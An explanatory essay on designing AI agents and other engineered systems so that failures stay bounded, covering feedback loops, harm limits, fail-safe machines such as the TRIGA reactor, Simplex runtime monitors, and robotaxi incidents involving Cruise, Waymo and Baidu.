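# Designing AI failures to be bounded rather than runaway

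## Why do some failures stay small while others run away?

Engineers expect what they build to fail sometimes, and they treat the size of failures as a separate design question from their frequency. A fuse, for example, limits the damage a short circuit can do to the wiring, but it doesn't prevent the short circuit. Power stations, stock exchanges and large websites have similar safeguards. Builders of AI agents now face the same problem because companies let agents spend money and change files. An agent here is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its records and enforces its limits.

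Suppose a company has an agent pay its suppliers overnight. The agent pays a $400 invoice but sends the money to an account the supplier no longer uses. When it checks the invoice and finds it still marked unpaid, it stops and leaves a note for the morning staff, so only $400 has gone to the wrong account.

Now suppose that everything happens the same way up to the check. The agent finds that the invoice still shows as unpaid, concludes that the payment failed, and pays the same wrong account again. This leaves the invoice unpaid, so the agent keeps paying. At one payment every five minutes, it makes 96 payments in an eight-hour night and loses $38,400 before the staff arrive.

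A failure is bounded if the design caps its total harm, whether or not anyone reacts in time. It is runaway if the harm keeps growing until something outside the process stops it. The agent that paid 96 times was a runaway failure. Whether the other agent's failure was bounded depends on why it stopped. If the harness allows only one payment per invoice, the design capped the harm at $400. If the agent stopped only because the model happened to interpret the situation correctly, the design set no limit and the harm stayed at $400 by luck.

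### Errors that feed on themselves

An error that makes later errors more likely or larger is a compounding error. How far it goes depends on the loop gain, the factor that multiplies the error from one round to the next. In the simplest model,

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + s

where x(t) is the size of the error in round t, g is the loop gain, and s is the new error that enters from outside in each round. Start from 0 with s = 1. With g = 0.8 the error runs 1, 1.8, 2.44 and so on, and settles at 5, the level at which the loop removes as much in each round as s adds. With g = 1.2 it runs 1, 2.2, 3.64, passes 186 after 20 steps, and never settles.

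For any gain from 0 up to (but not including) 1, the error levels off at s/(1 − g). That level is 20 times s for a gain of 0.95 and 100 times s for a gain of 0.99, so a technically stable system can still magnify every small disturbance a hundredfold. The gain also determines whether removing the original cause shrinks the error. If s drops to zero, the error roughly halves every three rounds at g = 0.8, but keeps growing by a fifth each round at g = 1.2.

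Nuclear engineers call this kind of gain k. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines it as the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before. The chain reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, and operators adjust k to hold a running reactor at 1. The agent that kept paying also had a gain of exactly 1, since each wrong payment led to one more.

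In software, the gain is rarely constant. It can be below 1 in normal operation and rise above 1 when the system is under strain, and the failure then continues after its trigger is gone. Computer scientists call this a metastable failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a small simulated example. A server can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. A client that waits more than 5 seconds sends its request again, up to five times. The simulation raises the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returns it to 5. If the server's queue can hold 150 requests, the server does not recover before the run ends, even though the load is back to half its capacity. If the queue can hold only 35, the server recovers.

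A request at the back of a queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds, three times the client's limit. The server therefore spends its time on requests that clients have already repeated, and 5 new requests a second can turn into as many as 30. With a queue of 35, the longest wait is about 3.5 seconds, so the answer usually arrives before the client resends. However, the server turns away more requests during the surge when the queue is short.

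Retry storms of this kind are common in real outages. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, mostly from public incident reports, though a few of the reports were too vague to be sure. Retries kept more than half of the failures going. The longest, at IBM, lasted over three days. At Amazon Web Services, metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages in a decade. Operators often accept the risk because running this way lets a system handle more requests. In one of the paper's examples, a database can handle 300 requests a second, and a cache (a store of ready answers) that deals with 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

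This can happen even when no single part is broken. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace the loop to parts that each respond sensibly to trouble. The client resends because a missing answer may mean a lost message, and the server works through its backlog in order. Each response makes it harder for the other part to recover. Engineers usually respond to the emergency by turning requests away, as they did in over 55% of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. Farahbakhsh and colleagues think this doesn't address the cause. In their model, making clients wait longer before each successive retry eliminates the failure, but they prefer having the server answer original requests before repeats, because that avoids the added delay. Limiting the number of retries is not enough. In a simulation by Isaacs and colleagues, the server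 got stuck even though clients gave up after five retries.

### Harm that simply continues

Plenty of damage involves no feedback at all. A program with the wrong price list makes one bad sale after another, none of them causing the next, until somebody switches it off. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes to software that kept sending unwanted orders. Here the worst case is a simple product. If harmful actions come at rate r, each does at most m of harm, and it takes a time t_d to notice and a further t_s to stop the process, then

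harm ≤ r · m · (t_d + t_s)

Suppose an agent sends 4 wrong payments a minute, each of at most $200, and the staff need 45 minutes to notice and 5 more to stop it. The harm is at most 4 × $200 × 50 = $40,000.

Safeguards differ in which of these numbers they change. A rate limit, which limits how many actions the agent may take in a given time, lowers r. A tripwire, a preset condition that triggers an alarm, a pause or a shutdown, shortens t_d, and it also shortens t_s if it shuts the agent down by itself. Narrower permissions lower m. A hard cap automatically stops the run when it reaches a set total of actions, time or money. With a cap of N actions, the harm is at most N·m, whatever t_d and t_s are.

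| Safeguard | What changes | Most that the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $40,000 |
| Limit on the size of a payment | m falls from $200 to $50 | $10,000 |
| Rate limit | r falls from 4 a minute to 1 | $10,000 |
| Tripwire that alerts staff | t_d falls from 45 minutes to 5 | $8,000 |
| Quicker off switch | t_s falls from 5 minutes to 1 | $36,800 |
| Hard cap | N = 25 payments | $5,000 |

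The off switch helps little here because nearly all the lost time is spent noticing the fault. The agents' losses differ more when nobody is watching. If the fault starts on a Friday evening and staff discover it 60 hours later, the agent without safeguards can lose about $2.9 million and the agent with the rate limit about $720,000, while the agent with the hard cap still loses at most $5,000. A rate limit alone therefore slows a runaway failure but doesn't bound it. It does help against self-reinforcing errors, because it limits r when the loop would otherwise raise it, which turns exponential growth into linear growth.

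A hard cap keeps damage small only if m is small, and m depends on the blast radius, meaning everything a component could damage with the access it holds. A cap of one action doesn't help if that action can delete the customer database. The cap also has to cover all copies of the agent together, since ten copies with a cap of 25 payments each can make 250. And a cap blocks good actions as well as bad ones. An agent capped at 25 payments will stop there even if the company really does owe 300 suppliers.

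In *The Calculus of Service Availability*, Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) give an example from Google of how short the two times can get when a person has to respond. A service that aims to be up 99.99% of the time may be down for about 53 minutes a year. Setting aside half of that for failures in other services it depends on, and allowing for the expected number of outages, leaves 17 minutes for each one: 2 to raise the alarm, 5 for an engineer to start work and 10 to fix the problem. They advise automating the switch to a backup wherever possible, because bringing in a person probably uses up the allowance. Letting the paying agent run for 17 minutes would still cost up to $13,600.

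Car makers have to meet a far stricter limit. ISO 26262, the safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, defines a fault tolerant time interval: the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that time. The interval is less precise than it looks because, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can record precisely when a fault occurred but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins.

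### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

The harm formula assumes that somebody can recognise the failure and that stopping it still helps. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied systems in which neither is true, beginning with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and set out his theory in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) describes a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact in a way nobody expected and the result cascades through the system.

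He held that interactive complexity and tight coupling together make such accidents inevitable. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that operators either cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one rapidly affects the rest. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, stresses that once a step in a tightly coupled process has begun, the process has to finish within a certain period. Complexity lengthens t_d because operators do not understand what they are seeing. Tight coupling raises the loop gain and leaves less time to react effectively. A complex system with slack gives people time to work out what went wrong.

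Perrow concluded that some systems with the potential for catastrophe should not exist. Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic. As they read him, the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning spare parts and extra safety devices, and they agree that redundancy adds complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove hazards, simplify the system, or loosen the coupling between its parts. Air traffic control deliberately loosens coupling by dividing the sky into sectors with strictly controlled handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Designers also don't have to foresee every cause of failure. Ships carry lifeboats even though no one has listed every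 way a ship can sink, and the same reasoning supports putting a hard cap on an agent.

The two sides are closer than they sound here, since Perrow also recommended building systems from modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. They disagree about systems that are impractical to divide, and for those the historical record supports his theory only modestly. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but Perrow himself blamed both on bad management, which he said complexity and coupling had "aided" but not caused.

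### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers, who study how far people can justifiably trust a system, distinguish between failures, errors and faults, words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from the correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant, and many errors never become visible outside the system.

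In the invented cases, the out-of-date account number in the supplier list is a fault that lies dormant until an invoice from that supplier comes in. The agent's plan to pay that account is an error, and the failure happens when the money leaves. Correcting the list would remove the fault, and checking the account holder's name before paying would catch the error. A hard cap would only limit how bad the failure gets.

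These definitions apply to agents, with some complications. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, count the harness as part of the agent, so a fault may lie in the model or in the software around it. They also point out that a standard defence against double payment may not work. Conventional software attaches a unique key to each request so that the receiving system can recognise and discard repeats. An agent's model writes the request afresh each time, and the new version may not match the old key. Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier recorded state, does not undo effects already sent outside the system. Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored in this way can repeat payments it had already made.

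The term "circuit breaker" has three meanings in this field. On a financial exchange, it is a trading halt triggered by a preset price move. In software, it is a component that blocks calls to a service after repeated failures, then lets a few test calls through before restoring normal access. It is also the name of a 2024 training method that interrupts a language model's harmful output, but the term is not used in that sense below.

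A safe state is the condition a system should enter when nobody can trust it to keep running. A fail-safe system enters that state automatically when a part breaks, as a lift does when its brakes grip after the cable snaps. Graceful degradation means performance falls step by step as conditions worsen, instead of collapsing. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault because stopping would be dangerous, as with an aircraft's flight controls.

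## How do engineers make machines fail safe?

A lift's brakes grip when the cable snaps because the tension in the cable was holding them open. Many fail-safe machines similarly need tension, pressure or electric current to keep running, and stop when they lose it. On old railways, a signal's arm fell back to "stop" if the cable that moved it broke.

### Brakes, pedals and fuses

In a railway air brake, a pipe full of compressed air runs the length of the train. Each carriage has a small tank, which fills from the pipe, and a valve that responds to the difference in pressure between the tank and the pipe. While the pipe is at full pressure, the brakes stay off. To slow down, the driver lets air out of the pipe, and each valve sends air from its tank into a cylinder that presses the brakes on. If a coupling breaks, the pipe tears open and both parts of the train brake, including the part with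 no driver. In an earlier design, the driver pumped air down the pipe to apply the brakes, so a torn pipe left the train without brakes.

The air brake works well when pressure drops suddenly but can fail when it drops slowly, because the stored air can also leak away. At Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013, firefighters shut down the engine of a parked oil train after a small fire. Without the engine to run the compressor, air leaked out of the locomotive brakes. Too few handbrakes had been applied to hold the train, which rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Heavy trucks use springs to apply the parking brake and air to hold it off, so the brake stays on even if all the air escapes.

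A dead-man's control stops a machine if its operator fails. A train driver has to keep a pedal or handle pressed, and if the driver collapses and releases it, the brakes come on. Many lawnmowers have a similar lever that stops the blade when the user lets go. But the control detects only pressure, so it can miss that a driver is incapacitated. Near Waterfall in Australia in 2003, a driver had a heart attack and the weight of his legs kept the pedal down. The train derailed at speed, killing seven people. Computers have a counterpart called a watchdog timer, which restarts the machine if the program stops resetting the timer. It can also miss a failure, because a faulty program may go on resetting it.

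A fuse is a thin strip of metal that carries the same current as the wiring it protects. The heat in the strip grows with the square of the current, so three times the current produces nine times the heat. The strip melts and breaks the circuit before the wires in the wall get hot enough to start a fire. The excess current supplies the energy that stops it, and the only damage is to a part that costs very little. Some fire doors work the same way, with a metal link that holds the door open until heat melts it. A fuse has to be the right size to protect the wiring. If somebody replaces a 5-amp fuse with a 30-amp one, the wires may burn even though the new fuse works as designed.

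### A reactor that limits its own power

In the summer of 1956, a group of physicists under Edward Teller tried to get the same kind of protection without relying on any part to move or melt. Control rods limit a reactor's chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. According to Fouquet, Razvi and Whittemore (2003), who all worked at General Atomics, if someone started the reactor and instantly removed all its control rods, it had to settle at a steady power without melting any fuel (*TRIGA research reactors*). The result was the TRIGA, a small research reactor made by General Atomics.

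The design relies on the fact that slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones. In most water-cooled reactors, the water around the fuel slows the neutrons down. During a sudden surge, the fuel heats up well before the water does, so the water keeps slowing neutrons. TRIGA fuel is a mixture of uranium and zirconium hydride, and the hydrogen in the hydride does much of the slowing. When the fuel heats up, its hydrogen atoms vibrate more strongly. A slow neutron that hits one can gain energy in steps of 0.14 electronvolts, each more than five times the neutron's typical energy before the collision. The faster neutron travels further before uranium captures it and is more likely to leave the fuel rod. The water outside slows these neutrons again, but some never return to the uranium, so fewer atoms split and the power falls. Because the hydrogen is inside the fuel, the effect starts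 as soon as the fuel warms.

Operators trigger such surges on purpose, for experiments. *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, a training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes a record of one from January 2003. Ejecting a control rod raised k, the gain of the chain reaction, to about 1.014. About 0.7% of the neutrons from fission appear only after a delay, so the immediate gain was about 1.007. A generation of neutrons lasts only 43 millionths of a second, so even at this gain the power nearly triples every 6 milliseconds. The power peaked at 523 megawatts, about 2,000 times the level at which a typical small TRIGA runs, and stayed above half that peak for 21.7 milliseconds. The fuel reached 259 °C.

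A simple model explains why the surge ended. Let δ be the amount by which the immediate gain exceeds 1, here 0.007, and let α be the amount by which each degree of warming reduces it, about 0.0001. The power stops rising when the fuel has warmed by

δ/α = 0.007/0.0001 = 70 °C

because the gain is then back to 1. The reactor is still producing a great deal of heat at that moment, so the fuel goes on warming and the gain drops below 1. In the model the average rise ends at twice the first figure, 140 °C, though the hottest fuel gets hotter than that. The ceiling depends only on δ and α. It is therefore a bounded failure, provided the design also limits how large δ can get. According to Simnad, Foushee and West (1976), in *Fuel Elements for Pulsed TRIGA® Research Reactors*, the fuel's developers wanted the surge to end before any damage even if all the core's spare reactivity went in at once.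 (Reactivity measures how far k is above or below 1.)

Other fuels have much less margin. In tests in Idaho on reactors with plates of uranium-aluminium alloy, a jump in reactivity 20% larger than the one in the 2003 record damaged the fuel, and one 80% larger violently destroyed the core. TRIGA fuel has repeatedly survived jumps twice as large. According to General Atomics' *TRIGA® History*, the company has built 66 of the reactors in 24 countries and none has harmed the design's safety record. But the largest produces only 16 megawatts, and the physics protects only against a surge in power. Fuel keeps giving off heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops. If the pool drains, air alone can cool a low-power TRIGA, but the IAEA text advises operators of more powerful ones to consider whether they need an emergency cooling system.

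### Why the emergency stop at Chernobyl made things worse

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water cools the fuel and graphite blocks slow the neutrons. The water affects the chain reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons. When some of it boils, the steam absorbs fewer neutrons while the graphite keeps slowing the rest, so the power rises and boils more water. The void coefficient is the change in reactivity for a given change in the share of steam. In an RBMK it could be positive, meaning more steam added power.

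In normal operation other effects outweighed the steam, and the overall feedback stayed negative. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by the agency's safety advisers, explains how the balance changed. The void coefficient depended on the age of the fuel and on how many control rods were in the core. On the night of the accident the staff were testing the turbine generator. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts or more but could reach only 200, and they had raised almost all the rods. This made the void coefficient strongly positive. The cooling water was also entering the core close to its boiling point. Four of the eight pumps drew their power from the turbine, so when the staff cut off its steam, those pumps slowed and steam in the core increased.

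Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that an operator pressed the emergency stop at 1:23:40. Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power was above 530 megawatts and climbing too fast.

The problem was the design of the rods. Below the part that absorbed neutrons, each had a length of graphite, which kept water out of the channel when the operators raised the rod. With a rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction there sped up. The absorbing part was entering at the top, where it did little to slow that reaction because the two halves of the core were by then behaving almost like separate reactors. Full insertion took 18 seconds. The operating log records "severe shocks"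 and rods that stopped before they reached the bottom.

Nobody knows for certain whether the rods started the final surge. The IAEA review calls their effect "probably a decisive contributory factor", but another view is that the slowing pumps and warmer water were enough by themselves. Either way, an emergency stop that can add power is a serious defect, and engineers had known about this one since tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but made none. It was widely believed in the industry that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

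Perrow blamed Chernobyl on bad management, and three years of inaction on a known flaw supports him. But the accident also involved the kind of interaction his theory describes, since the control rods were dangerous mainly when the reactor was in an unusual state, and the operators didn't know that this state made them dangerous. The 1992 review shifted much of the blame from the operators to the design, though it still criticised them for changing the test on the spot.

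### Passive and active safety

The TRIGA's protection is passive. The heat that makes a surge dangerous also ends it, so nothing has to detect the surge or decide what to do. Fouquet and colleagues call this "inherent" safety and contrast it with "engineered" safety. Chernobyl's emergency stop was active. Active protection needs a sensor or a person to notice the danger, something to decide what to do, and an actuator, such as a motor or valve, to do it. If any of these fails, the protection fails. People can also switch it off. At Chernobyl, operators could bypass some automatic shutdowns by connecting a wire between two terminals, and the procedures sometimes allowed it.

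Many machines combine the two. Some reactors hang their control rods from electromagnets, so the rods drop by themselves in a power cut. If the chain reaction surges while the electricity is still on, a sensor has to detect it and cut the current to the magnets.

Passive protection is hard to adapt. A fuse cuts power to a hospital ventilator just as it does to a kettle, and it does nothing about a gas leak. Engineers therefore use active protection for many hazards, and they need a way to rate its reliability. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels. For protection that has to act no more than about once a year, the levels are based on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the protection doesn't work when needed.

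| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Fails about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

Take a system that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Suppose its sensor, its computer and its valve together develop a hidden dangerous fault once in a million hours, or about once in 114 years. Staff test it once a year, every 8,760 hours. A fault can appear at any point in the year and stays hidden until the next test, which is half a year on average. With λ for the fault rate and T for the time between tests, the probability of failure on demand is roughly

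λ·T/2 = 0.000001 × 8,760/2 ≈ 0.0044

The system fails about once in 230 demands, which meets level 2. If the pressure gets too high once every ten years, the system will fail to protect the tank about once every 2,300 years.

Adding a second, identical system helps much less if some faults can disable both at once. If the two fail independently, the chance of finding both broken is about (λT)²/3, or one in 39,000, which would meet level 4. If 5% of faults disable both, perhaps because the systems share a cabinet that floods, the chance rises to about one in 4,100, and the pair only meets level 3. Shared faults then account for 90% of the remaining risk, so a third identical system would hardly help.

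Software makes this worse, because every copy of a program contains the same bugs. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, experience with digital controls at nuclear plants shows that these shared faults are the main concern about common-cause failure. The usual defence is to build the second system differently. Bugs also don't develop at random over time, as wear in a valve does, so IEC 61508 prescribes methods for developing and checking software rather than relying on a failure rate.

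### The Simplex architecture

Those methods are hard to apply to a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody can check it line by line. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper, lets a complex controller run a machine most of the time without engineers having to verify or trust it. A second controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor, also simple, switches to the second controller before the machine enters a state from which the second controller could not recover. Engineers first used this arrangement to test new controllers on machines where a mistake would be dangerous.

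The hard part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a neural network drives a truck at 20 metres a second, and the simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The truck then needs v²/2a = 40 metres to stop. A switching threshold of 40 metres from an obstacle would be too late, though, because the truck could pass that point and speed up between the monitor's checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the network accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the truck covers 2 metres between checks, reaches 20.3 metres a second and needs another 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to take over if the obstacle is less than 43.2 metres away.

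If a check passes, braking is certain to still work at the next check, when the monitor repeats the test. The truck therefore can't hit a stationary obstacle that the monitor can see in time, whatever the network does, so nobody has to verify the network.

For most machines one formula isn't enough. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes using reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a machine could get into in the near future. If any of them is dangerous, the monitor switches to the simple controller. The paper also stresses that the simple controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again, not do the complex controller's job. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance and have applied it to flight control and spacecraft.

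Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two systems with neural networks as the complex controllers. One balanced a rod upright on the end of a rotating arm. Its monitor used the angles and speeds of the rod and arm, which make up the state x, to calculate xᵀPx, where the matrix P sets how much each part of the state counts. This number is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of a region from which the simple controller can recover. The researchers chose P to make this region as large as they could within the true limits.

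Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked the number and whether the network's latest command had arrived on time. It switched to the simple controller when the number reached 1, and returned control to the network only when the number had fallen to 0.1, to avoid switching rapidly between the two. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network's response made the rod less stable. The monitor then switched to the simple controller, which steadied the rod before the network took over again.

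The other system was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor, using a laser scanner to measure distances. Its safe controller limited the speed to 1.5 metres a second near an obstacle and 1 metre a second when the rover got closer. If the rover got closer still, the controller stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers made the network drive at a wall at about 3 metres a second, and the rover stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the speeds the network could command. The rover weaved and the speed limits took effect several times, but it reached the end without hitting anything. These were demonstration runs, and the paper gives no failure rate.

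### What the switch depends on

The guarantee holds only if the monitor can measure how close the machine is to the edge of the safe region. In the balancing experiment, a strict guarantee would have required predicting the next state, as in the truck example. Nesti and colleagues left this out because computing time was short and their region was already cautious. On the rover, they made the safety zones at the sides smaller than a cautious design would have, because the corridor was only two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They considered this safe because the network could not command a speed above 1 metre per second. The protection at the sides therefore depends partly on a limit in the untrusted network, and the simulated attack removed that limit.

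Chernobyl had a worse version of this problem. The effect of an emergency stop depended on how much control-rod absorption remained in the core. A computer 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate that amount, and the automatic protection didn't use the result. Builders of an AI agent that edits files or pays invoices usually have no equation for where safe operation ends, so they have to use cruder limits.

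The argument also assumes that whatever makes the complex controller fail won't also disable the monitor or the simple controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on self-driving systems, warns that spare copies are vulnerable to the design faults and shared errors common in learned components, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors instead. Nesti and colleagues isolated the safe software from the neural network's software, and in the balancing experiment they gave it a different operating system. On the rover, both sides ran Linux on the same chip and relied on the same laser scanner. If the scanner misses a glass door, the network may drive the rover at it and the monitor won't step in.

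Finally, the machine needs a safe state that the simple controller can reach. The rover could stop in its corridor and wait for a person, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

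## What if stopping is itself dangerous?

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. Both have safe states, on a runway or at the roadside, but they need working controls to get there. Engineers therefore make such machines fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault, at least until they reach a place where they can stop.

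### Handing a fault to the crew

Aircraft makers begin with spare equipment. If three computers calculate the same command and one gives a different answer, the other two outvote it and the flight continues. Two computers would not be enough, because a disagreement between them shows that one is wrong but not which. When too few parts still work to hold a vote, the system usually drops to a simpler mode with fewer automatic protections, and the pilots take over the rest.

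On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris flew into ice crystals over the Atlantic. The Airbus A330 had three sets of probes for measuring airspeed, but the ice blocked them at about the same time, so comparing their readings could not recover the true speed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Both responses were correct, because an autopilot that relies on a false speed can cause a crash.

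The aircraft was flying level and its engines were working. Holding the same angle and thrust would have kept it in the air until the probes cleared, which took less than a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the readings. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

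French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. When automation handles every ordinary flight, the crew gets little practice for the moment it disengages. A handover is safe only if the person taking over is prepared for it, and that person may have only seconds to work out what has gone wrong.

### The minimal risk condition

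A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it has to reach a safe state by itself. The industry calls this state a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that the term overstates how safe the condition is, because the risk need not be the lowest possible and J3016 is explicitly not a safety standard. California requires manufacturers to describe how their cars reach this condition, and how the cars make a controlled stop if they can't reach it.

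Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had several ways of stopping its cars, which are listed in an engineering analysis attached to a filing by Cruise (2024). A car with a fault that made its driving less reliable would pull over somewhere safe at the roadside. If it lost part of its main driving system, a secondary system would slow it gradually and steer it clear of junctions. If it lost the whole main system, it would brake quickly and stop in its lane. This is graceful degradation, but the type of stop depended on what was wrong with the car, and the danger may be outside the car.

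### A car that stopped and then pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody in it. The car braked too late, hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

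After a collision, Cruise's software either pulled the car over or kept it where it was, according to the recall report published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In this case it mistook the collision for a side impact. The woman had been too close to the car for its laser scanners to detect her properly. A camera on the left showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

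The car could have continued for up to 30 metres. It stopped sooner because a slipping wheel triggered one of the fallback modes. Those modes could respond to a car that was not moving properly, but not to a person beneath it. The engineering analysis found no broken hardware or software. As with Chernobyl's emergency stop, a safety measure added to the harm because of the state the system was in when the measure was triggered.

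Pulling over is often the better choice after a scrape, since a stopped car blocks traffic and may cause another crash. If a person is under the car, the only safe action is to stay still. A designer therefore can't pick one safe state in advance, and a car that can't tell which situation it is in needs a default. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. He suspects that Cruise made its cars so quick to move partly because it was criticized when earlier ones got stuck in traffic. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars.

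### When the whole fleet waits

Two years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had a problem with cars waiting for remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind.

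The cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Just over 800 cars had entered the area, a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, so some stopped repeatedly. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and once spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

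One car waiting at a junction for half a minute does little harm. A simple calculation shows how the same wait can block a city. Waymo refused to tell the city how many cars it had for each remote worker, so the figures here are invented. Suppose there are 800 cars and 20 workers, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 a minute. If each car asks once an hour, about 13 requests arrive a minute and hardly anyone waits. In the power cut, each car needs an answer after every 10 minutes of driving. If W is the number of minutes it then waits, including the answer itself, the queue settles where

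800/(10 + W) = 40, so W = 10 minutes

Each car now spends as long waiting as driving, and at any moment 400 are stopped at junctions. With only 400 cars in the area, the same staff could just about keep up. This fits Waymo's explanation that it introduced the checks early on, when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo eventually suspended the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It now sends them information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. That shortens the queue, but it also means fewer human checks when conditions on the streets are unusual. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and a car with no connection can't request a human check. An earthquake would be a harder test, and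 Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would handle one properly.

### Fleet-wide stops in 2026

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in traffic across Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. At least 100 cars stopped, and police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered their minimal risk strategy of stopping where they were. Several drivers rear-ended stopped cars, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. Baidu had still not published a cause by September, according to FintecDaily's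 *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

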